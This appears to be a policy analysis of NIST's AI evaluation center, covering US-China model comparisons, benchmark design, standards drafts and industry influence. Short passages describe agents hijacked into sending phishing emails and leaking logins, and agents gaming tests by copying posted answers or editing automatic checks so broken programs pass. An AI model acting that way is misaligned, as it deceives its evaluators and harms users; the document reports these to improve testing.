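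Equal weights are a reasonable choice, and the center disclosed them. But by July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its tests without explaining why, which makes the May and July results harder to compare. The change is hardly a sign of bias against China, since a Chinese model had done badly on that test.

### How many months behind?

The center also expresses gaps in ability as gaps in time, which takes some interpretation because companies release models only every few weeks or months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a tester can compare a Chinese model with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit a smooth line through the scores.

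On Epoch AI's overall index of ability, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That put it between GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November and scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore eight months behind GPT-5 and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. The center fits lines to the scores, so its estimate doesn't depend on just one American model.

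The center's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months is close to those of other testers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute used its own hacking tests and came close to the center's result for GLM-5.2. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The institute sometimes works with the center, but it ran these tests separately.

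The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that the center probably had a political agenda, and pointed out that the center's chart showed a widening gap while an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. Different tests and weights could produce that discrepancy without any bias. The center's next report also weakens the charge, because it put GLM-5.2 only about six months behind. The British institute found that the gap in hacking between open-weight models and the best closed ones had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

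Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A gap that small can still represent several months of progress. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.3% higher than GPT-5, which had come out three months earlier.

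### SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench

GLM-5.2's software engineering results show how much the choice of test can matter. It trails GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36.3 points on PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of 489 real problems from popular software projects, in which the model fixes existing code. PortBench is a private test built by the center, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works.

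| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (US) | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73 | 41 |

The PortBench gap is about seven times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The gap is smaller on SWE-Bench Verified partly because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. But converting the percentages to odds still leaves a gap of about 58 points on the center's scale for SWE-Bench Verified and 278 for PortBench. The conversion is rough because PortBench gives partial credit.

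Contamination could explain the contrast, since the problems in SWE-Bench Verified are public. If GLM-5.2 could solve only 60% of fresh problems of this kind, it would still reach 75.3% if it had memorized the solutions to about 38% of the test. The center suggested this explanation when it disputed Z.ai's coding claims and called PortBench "uncontaminated". But American developers train on public code too, and the center has not shown that GLM-5.2 memorized more than GPT-5.5 did.

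The two tests may also measure different skills. Rewriting a whole program takes longer than fixing one fault, and a model that is good at repairs can still lose track of a large project. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified but loses to it by about 17 on PortBench, so a large reversal can also occur between two American models. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same two scores as the Chinese models, which is good evidence that PortBench does not single out Chinese models, although it doesn't show why all three do so badly.

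The center chose which private test to build. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing in Chinese, which the center did not test. A private benchmark of Chinese writing might have produced a much smaller gap, or a Chinese lead. The center said in May that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. Such a commitment would prevent it from dropping tests that American models lost, but the center did not point to any public record of it. A tester can also commit in advance to subjects in which it expects one side to do well.

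Outsiders could investigate some of this by writing new repair and program-rewriting tasks. If GLM-5.2 did much worse on the new repairs than on SWE-Bench Verified while GPT-5.5 did not, contamination would be the likely cause. If GLM-5.2 handled the new repairs well but still failed at rewriting programs, it would probably lack skill at rewriting. Outsiders still could not tell whether PortBench itself is sound, because they cannot read its tasks or check its grading. In May the center promised a detailed description, but its July assessment described PortBench in two sentences.

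This secrecy is one of Hartford's main complaints in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which calls the 2025 report "advocacy research" because nobody could reproduce its private benchmarks. Hartford makes AI models without the usual restrictions and has a stake in open-weight models, but the complaint is fair. The center has a good reason to keep the questions secret while it is still using them, but no good reason to hide how it wrote and checked them.

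The center's overall conclusion doesn't depend much on PortBench. Under the weights it used in May, the test counted for at most a tenth of the total. GLM-5.2 also trails GPT-5.5 by 31 points on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles that anyone can run. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on those puzzles is weaker evidence, because the center tested it on only some of them and used its ability scale to estimate the overall result. The center still named CTF-Archive as one of the tests on which DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

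### Did the models compete under the same conditions?

The center took several steps to let the Chinese models perform as well as they could. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check its setup. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. A tester that wanted the model to score badly could have left out the prompt and truthfully reported the lower scores.

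Equal conditions can still favor one side. On several tests of agents, the center gave each model the same budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. But token prices vary widely between companies. In the British tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $85, a buyer could run DeepSeek about 70 times, which might be enough to solve some tasks it failed on the first try. Equal token budgets make sense for studying what a model can do in one attempt, but they are much less useful to someone with a fixed amount of money.

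The center's handling of safeguards also affects the comparison. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of the American models without the filters their companies run around them. That suits a test of dangerous skills, but the American versions that ordinary customers use would probably score lower on the hacking tests. For the safeguard tests, the center turned the filters back on and compared the American products with Chinese models that had no added filters. That matches what people get when they run a downloaded model themselves, but it does not show that the Chinese companies trained their models less carefully, since the American filters may account for some of the difference.

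### Which price comparison is fair?

The 2025 report also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. The finding concerned the cost of completing tasks, though Hartford dismissed it as an unexplained claim about the price per token. Cost per task is a better measure because a model with cheap tokens can use far more of them.

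Choosing which American model to compare is harder. In 2026 the center excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The result varied partly because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but less for output and only a fifth as much for input it had already processed.

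This filter compares DeepSeek with the American model that is hardest to beat on price, which helps a buyer who wants to know whether any American model offers the same quality for less. It doesn't show how Chinese and American prices compare in general. The British institute compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability, and found that Opus cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 against $0.28). Both comparisons can be accurate, but a headline based on either would be misleading unless it named the American model.

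The center also counts costs only on tasks that both models solve, which makes a model that often fails look cheaper than it is. Suppose model A costs $1 per attempt and solves 80% of tasks, while model B costs $0.70 and solves 50%. On the tasks they both solve, B looks 30% cheaper. But a buyer also pays for failed attempts, so each solved task costs $1.25 with A and $1.40 with B. This method probably had little effect on the comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose overall abilities were almost the same.

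Chinese models are not always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the median model on one set of tests. Running the whole set cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 57% less than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2.

The center found DeepSeek more expensive in 2025 but cheaper on most tests in 2026. This change is evidence that its comparisons are fair, since the later result was awkward for a government promoting American AI. Even the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report warning about Chinese models, found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

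### The test of political narratives

The 2025 report said DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported fairly low rates for DeepSeek V3.1, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. A ratio alone makes a difference of a few percentage points sound larger than it is.

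The assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking was more informative because it separated the results by language. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the center asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This matters much more to a company building a service for Chinese speakers than to one with only Spanish-speaking customers. The center called these figures rates of censorship, although agreeing with an official position is not the same as refusing to discuss it.

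Hartford objected that the center never tested American models for American bias. American models took the same test, but it measured only agreement with Beijing, so the objection stands. The subject came from the White House's AI Action Plan, which explains why the center ran the test but doesn't make it even-handed. A neutral version would also include questions on which Washington's official account is disputed and count how often each model repeated either government's position.

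### The Commerce Secretary's summary

Lutnick said the 2025 report made it clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That fairly describes the hacking results, where DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 36.7% on CVE-Bench and GPT-5 scored 65.6%, but it poorly describes the knowledge and mathematics results. V3.1 was within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks the center later listed in its Kimi report.

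The American models in the comparison also came from just two companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that xAI's Grok was missing, and there was no Google model either. These omissions left buyers with less information, but they cannot have exaggerated the American lead, because adding another American model could only raise the best American score or leave it unchanged.

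Lutnick also called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." Hartford replied that the report contained no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors, and that a downloaded model sends nothing to China. This is a good answer to the rumors of spying Hartford was responding to, but it doesn't address the center's findings on hijacking. In the center's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. A hijacked agent with access to someone's email could do the same even if the model ran on that person's computer, whoever made the model.

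NIST's announcement added to the slant by listing "adoption" among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged. Popularity is a weak measure of a model's quality, and the same announcement reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January 2025. The three later assessments had no statement from Lutnick and used more cautious language. The GLM-5.2 report calls several of its conclusions only probable. It also reports that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, results that someone trying to discredit the model would probably have omitted.

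### What the center publishes about American models

The center has published a separate assessment of each new Chinese model it considered important, but it has not done the same for American models. It can, however, publish a report on a leading American model when the developer cooperates. NIST's list of the center's work includes two joint reports with Britain from 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

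The GLM-5.2 report also gives nine capability scores each for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which is useful to anyone choosing among them. But the text is about GLM-5.2's strengths and weaknesses. Readers have to notice for themselves that Opus 4.8 does much worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, and the center doesn't explain why.

The joint British and American report on Kimi K3, which covered only hacking, gave even less information about the American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models write attacks, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The report did not name those models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or tell whether ordinary customers can use them. The joint report scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same test, compared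 with 21.4% in the center's report six days earlier. NIST did not explain the difference, which was small next to the American lead but more than twice the standard error in the earlier report.

The center has ordinary reasons for publishing more about Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directed it to do so, and it can download an open-weight model without signing a confidential agreement. The reported halt on publication in June may also have stopped reports on American models. But none of this explains why the center published no separate assessment of an American model that was on sale before June. It had the scores, and many of its tests require only the access any paying customer has.

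Reporting on only one country's models can mislead readers even if officials never withhold a report because of its result. Suppose three in ten models from each country have a serious security flaw, and the center tests ten Chinese models and ten American ones. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will read about three flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. A developer who switches to an American model because of those reports will be no safer.

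## Can convening produce complete and current tests?

The center mostly chose the subjects itself when it compared American and Chinese models. NIST can also ask companies, universities and civil society groups what it should test and how. Since 2023 it has done this through a consortium, public comment on drafts, proposals for private standards bodies and an international network of government testers. These efforts have produced useful guidance on running tests but almost no tests.

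### The consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and its work began in January 2024. It launched with about 200 members and grew to about 280. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, the members include state and local governments, nonprofits and large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the members did good work in private.

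On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus from safety to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" that August, with six task groups:

- One helps write a standard on testing.
- One looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- One writes templates for documenting data and models.
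- One develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.
- One works with IARPA, the research arm of the intelligence agencies, on problems such as misinformation and faulty reasoning in models that intelligence analysts use.
- One restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security.

None of these groups has the job of ranking models. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives members wording for public mentions of the consortium, including a statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products" through it.

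Consortium members in a task group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback on the October 2026 guidance about AI agents that break their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance came out 33 months after the consortium began work, but only five months after a NIST workshop on the subject. NIST can evidently move fairly quickly when the topic is narrow and it keeps control of the text.

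### NIST AI 800-2 and public comment

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft without joining the consortium. On January 30, 2026, the center published NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which are graded by software or another AI model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gave the public 60 days to comment.

The first part of the draft covers choosing a benchmark. Testers should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures it directly or only measures something related. For example, an insurer that wants a model to process claims might find only a test of insurance law. It could use that test, but should not report the score as a measure of claims processing.

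The second part covers running the test. Conditions should allow a fair comparison between models and resemble real use, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). Testers should also guard against cheating and control costs, because a model can score higher when more is spent on its reasoning. The third part covers reporting. Testers should give the statistical uncertainty in each score and make no claims beyond what they tested.

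This is mostly standard scientific practice, but AI testers don't always follow it. NIST has noted that some published benchmark results have no error bars and that many evaluations lack a human score for comparison. The draft also says that automated benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and work less well when the task is subjective or involves people.

The center said it did not plan to publish the comments, although the law might require it to disclose them. Some commenters published their own, including a group of researchers who study the reliability of AI agents (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). Readers can see what these commenters wanted, but not what a company asked for privately or whether the center accepted it. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, NIST promised to disclose comments on its cryptographic standards,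 and it could easily do the same for guidance on testing AI.

### NIST AI 800-3 and two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026, the center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the larger population of similar questions.

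In the earlier example, models A and B answered the same 200 questions and scored 75% and 78%. If each model gives the same answers every time, B's benchmark accuracy is exactly 3 points higher, and rerunning the test will not change that. But the gap in generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so A could well score higher than B on a different set of 200 questions.

Most models don't give the same answers every time, which adds a second source of error. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score on one run has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging ten runs cuts this to about 1.3 points. The tester would learn nothing new from running model A ten times, because its answers never change. The tester needs more questions to learn more about A's generalized accuracy.

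NIST AI 800-3 separates the two sources of error with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. Like the scale the center used to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro, the method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It also assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

The center and the laboratory applied the method to 22 models and three public benchmarks. Some of the models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from one benchmark, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. These models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. A tester would therefore gain more from writing new questions for the table set and from repeating the existing questions in the logic set.

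The method can also help find bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with how hard the questions were for models. Different things may be hard for people and models, or the ratings may be wrong. An unexpectedly hard question may also have a mistake in its answer key, so testers can use the method to choose which questions to check.

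But generalized accuracy has a clear meaning only if the questions represent some larger population. Experts usually write whatever questions they can think of, which is not a random sample. The formula can produce a precise estimate of accuracy on "similar questions" even when nobody can say which questions count as similar.

### The November draft on uplift

In January the center said it expected to write guidance on other types of evaluation. On November 24 it published a draft on one of them, uplift studies (NIST SP 2400-801). These studies compare how well people do a task with a model and with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The comparison matters for safety because a model with extensive knowledge of biology may still be of little practical help to a beginner in a laboratory.

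These studies need many people. If 20 of 100 volunteers succeed at a laboratory task with a search engine, and 30 of another 100 succeed with a model's help, the uplift is 10 percentage points, but its standard error is about 6 points, so the true effect could be zero. The study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

Recruiting and supervising nearly 600 people takes months, and developers may replace the model before the study ends. The comparison also changes over time, because people get better at using models and a search engine may give AI-written answers, so that both groups are using AI. Guidance could make these studies more consistent, but they would still be slow. The 90-day comment period ends in February 2027, so the final version will appear more than a year after the center said it would write such guidance.

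### Zero drafts for private standards bodies

Private organizations write most voluntary standards in the United States, through negotiations among experts that can take years. NIST kept hearing that AI standards had to be written faster and with input from a wider range of people, two goals that are hard to achieve together. In March 2025, it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts". NIST collects suggestions from the public, writes as complete a draft as it can, and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. Suggestions come by email, from the consortium, and from listening sessions held by other organizations, according to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

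NIST chose two topics from a list of four: documentation (what developers should publish about their data and models) and testing. For documentation, it released an outline in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026, with comments due by September 16, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). For testing, it opened an outline for comment on July 15, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on outline*. A year later, it still had only the outline for testing.

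The testing standard will not contain a benchmark. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) says the field is "developing too rapidly" for a specific technical standard, so it proposes common definitions and a framework for choosing methods. For example, it distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. A customer service chatbot that answers within two seconds, as the contract requires, passes that part of verification but fails validation if customers can't use its answers.

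NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. This protects the standard from political control by the Department of Commerce, but it also lets the experts on the standards committees remove anything a civil rights group or a small company persuaded NIST to include.

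### The international network

The center founded a network of government AI testing bodies in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025 with representatives of industry and technical organizations. On February 13, 2026, they published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

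In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* (2026), a fuller guide for independent evaluators. It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds detail on drawing out a model's best performance. Testers should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompt. If they want to know what each model can do, they will underestimate any model that their prompt works badly with. The center followed this principle when it used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests.

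The guidance also warns that automatic grading can push testers toward skills a machine can easily score, and it tells them to check the automatic grader against human judgments on a representative sample of answers. These improvements suggest that the network does more than hold meetings. The guidance also spread NIST's methods to other governments within six months of the January draft.

However, the network is not neutral in every respect. NIST wrote in February that the center's participation was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and that the center would keep advocating for American interests in the network. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too. These interests matter less for advice on error bars than they would for a shared test of political bias.

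### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has one new program that produces tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which launched in July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it. The program resembles NIST's older shared tasks and keeps the test data sealed so that developers can't train on them.

Organizations can take part in two ways, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026). A data provider supplies a useful task and a dataset that others cannot get, and learns how well leading models perform the task. A model provider submits a model and sees how it compares with others on the same data. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and publishes the results by name. For now, it picks datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

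All three of the first tasks combine pictures with text, as NIST's *AITE Overview* describes:

- **Quantum dots**, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a diagram of electrical measurements and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two dots or none. There are 641 trials.
- **Human genome variants.** The model sees a picture of a small region of the genome and decides whether a list of differences from the reference genome is correct. There are 10,000 trials.
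- **Public safety events.** The model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

NIST launched the program with results from a single model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls only "Example Model 1". On the genome task, the average of its two error rates (wrongly accepting a list and wrongly rejecting one) was 56%. That is significantly worse than the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer, which would make one error rate 100% and the other 0%. The task may be very hard, or the instructions may have misled the model. Results from other models would help NIST find out.

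NIST warns in its *FAQs* not to expect similar results on new data or tasks. It says some generalization might become possible once there are many datasets. The warning is appropriate, but it shows how far the program is from a benchmark for foundation models. A buyer who wants to know which model writes better software or gives safer medical advice will learn little from a test on quantum dots. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but has set no date.

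### Missing harms, languages and uses

Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), made the most detailed public criticism of what NIST's guidance leaves out. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance applied the draft to models that recommended houses to buyers, looking for steering, the practice of directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. The alliance concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when the tester chose what to measure, and that the draft gave no explicit guidance on civil rights.

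An average score can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a model gives suitable recommendations to 93% of white buyers and 81% of black buyers. If three quarters of the buyers are white and the rest are black, the overall score is 90%. The draft's advice on error bars would make the 90% more trustworthy but would not reveal the gap. NFHA wants testers to report results separately by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. It also wants NIST to support new benchmarks in areas such as lending, employment, health care and criminal justice.

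NIST AI 800-2 is a guide to method, so a tester can use it to study discrimination as well as mathematics. But people short of time tend to use existing benchmarks, which NFHA says were not designed to detect discrimination of this kind. In its letter, NFHA also asks NIST to "require" several practices, which NIST cannot do in voluntary guidance. Some of NFHA's requests are also unlikely to succeed under this administration. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the agency's tasks under the AI Action Plan include removing references to misinformation and diversity from its main framework for AI risk.

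Languages have received less attention than mathematics or hacking. NIST AI 800-3 used a benchmark with questions in several languages, and the center has tested whether Chinese models repeat official narratives in different languages. But none of the consortium's six announced groups is about languages, and none of the first AITE tasks tests them. The network's members could write good questions in Japanese, Korean or Swahili, but so far their joint guidance covers only how to use existing evaluations.

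That guidance also leaves out most of the tests that matter for serious risks, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and uplift studies. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing agents. The network may cover these subjects later.

NIST is encouraging organizations to fill gaps themselves. In August 2026 it published draft NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for building a customized evaluation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method would help a hospital test a model on its own work. But if every hospital builds a different test, the results won't show which model is better in general, and a small clinic that can't afford to build its own test will have nothing to consult.

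### Can the work keep pace with the models?

NIST's consultations usually take longer than the time between releases of leading models. NIST published its first draft on preventing the misuse of foundation models on July 26, 2024, and the second in January 2025. Newer work has moved at a similar pace or more slowly.

| Work | Start | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Work began, January 2024 | Feedback on incident guidance, October 2026 | 33 months |
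| Misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1) | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | 6 months |
| International network | Founded, November 2024 | Guidance for evaluators, July 2026 | 20 months |
| Zero draft on documentation | Project began, March 2025 | Full draft, July 2026 | 16 months |
| Zero draft on testing | Project began, March 2025 | Still an outline, July 2026 | More than 16 months |

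OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after NIST opened the testing outline for comment. By the time the outline was a year old, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and, to a small group, GPT-5.6.

The delay does little harm to advice that doesn't depend on the model. In five years, testers will still need to report uncertainty, and the formulas in NIST AI 800-3 work as well for a new model as for an old one. Benchmarks become outdated much faster. The network tells evaluators of leading models to check whether a benchmark is saturated, but a document published once a year can't keep a list of saturated benchmarks current. Someone has to keep running the tests and writing harder questions, and none of the four forms of consultation provides staff for that.

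Cheating also changes as models improve. Contamination gives a model the answers before the test, but an agent with internet access can look them up during it. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 hacking puzzles, and people have posted solutions to 20 of the others online. If it finds and copies half of those solutions, its score rises to 60% even though it is no better at hacking. An agent may also exploit a flaw in the grading. For example, if its task is to repair a program and it can edit the automatic checks, it can change them so that the broken program passes.

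The center has published research on agents that game their tests, and Smith reports that NIST AI 800-2 treats internet access as an especially important choice in test design. Cutting off the internet prevents a model from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic, since people who use agents usually let them search. A tester could instead provide a copy of the web saved before anyone posted the solutions. An agent could still exploit a flaw in the grading, so someone has to read a sample of what the agents did. A more capable model may also find a trick that nobody anticipated when NIST wrote the guidance, and a 60-day comment period slows the response.

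### Who has the time to take part?

Emailing a comment is easy, but following everything NIST publishes is a lot of work. In 2026, a small nonprofit that wanted to influence how the government tests AI could have commented on the benchmark guidance by March 31, the documentation draft by September 16 and the framework for customized evaluations by October 6. The uplift draft came out seven weeks later. Responding to each document takes someone who understands both the technical details and the harm the group cares about. A large AI company can assign staff who already run evaluations, while a housing charity may have no such staff. The 18 groups dealt with this by signing one letter, based on a test that one of them had already carried out.

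Taking part in the consortium is harder. Only organizations can join, so an independent researcher cannot take part alone. Each member must sign a research agreement with NIST that names everyone who will contribute, even informally, and must amend it before anyone new can contribute. A company's legal department can handle this routinely, but it is a burden for a group with five employees.

Members also agree to say nothing publicly about the consortium beyond the approved paragraph, except to share NIST's own announcements. They are supposed to send NIST drafts of any opinion pieces for clearance. NIST has a legitimate interest in stopping companies from advertising their membership as an endorsement, but the rule also makes it harder for a member to warn the public that the consortium is neglecting a serious harm.

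## How AI companies can shape the tests

The companies with the most to gain or lose from a government benchmark also have much of the knowledge needed to build one. Their engineers know how the models fail, so a tester who never spoke to them would write worse tests. Their involvement is capture only if it moves the tests toward the companies' interests at the public's expense.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how companies might capture American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems the government takes up, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of the information that policymakers receive in nine. These counts reflect what experts worried about, not how often companies succeeded. The study covered AI policy in general, so it is more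 useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence about NIST.

### Access that a company can withdraw

The NIST center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The first agreements date from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements. In May 2026 a spokesperson said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

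Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's agreement covered joint work to test its models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety (Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). NIST's public descriptions of the five agreements do not specify how a company can withdraw or who must approve a report before the center publishes it.

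The possibility that a company will withdraw can influence the center even if no company threatens to. Suppose the center tests two unreleased models a year from each of five companies. If it publishes a damaging report and the company withdraws, the public gains one report, but the center loses two evaluations a year for as long as the company stays away. Staff who care about safety could reasonably decide to withhold the report so they can keep testing, but if they do this every time, the public never sees a damaging report.

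The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and published only a handful. It has not published a breakdown by company, so outsiders can't tell whose models had serious problems. The public has learned of some problems from the companies themselves. In September 2025 NIST announced that the center had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security flaws, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts about the resulting improvements. Waiting for a fix before publishing a flaw is normal in computer security, because attackers could otherwise exploit it, but a company is unlikely to publicize a flaw it has decided not to fix.

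Regular testing also gives incumbents information that newcomers have to guess at. A developer that gets confidential results from each round learns what kinds of task the center favors and where its model loses points, even if it never sees the questions. The Cato Institute (2026) made a similar complaint about the White House's separate framework, alleging that only the evaluated companies know what the government is evaluating.

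However, companies also have reasons to stay. They get expert testing, and after the government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, any company would think carefully before refusing to cooperate. White House officials, not companies, reportedly halted publication that month. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in July technology companies were worried about the government's lack of openness in assessing models, which suggests that they did not control the process.

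### Who writes the drafts and comments

Regulators often have to ask companies for technical help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to advanced AI. A company can use its advantage by submitting more comments than anyone else or by making technical claims that outsiders cannot check.

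The best evidence on public comments is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709, more than any other group. But a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

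Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited two-thirds more sources than businesses did and more than three times as many legal sources. Industry as a whole therefore supplied more evidence than the figures for individual companies suggest.

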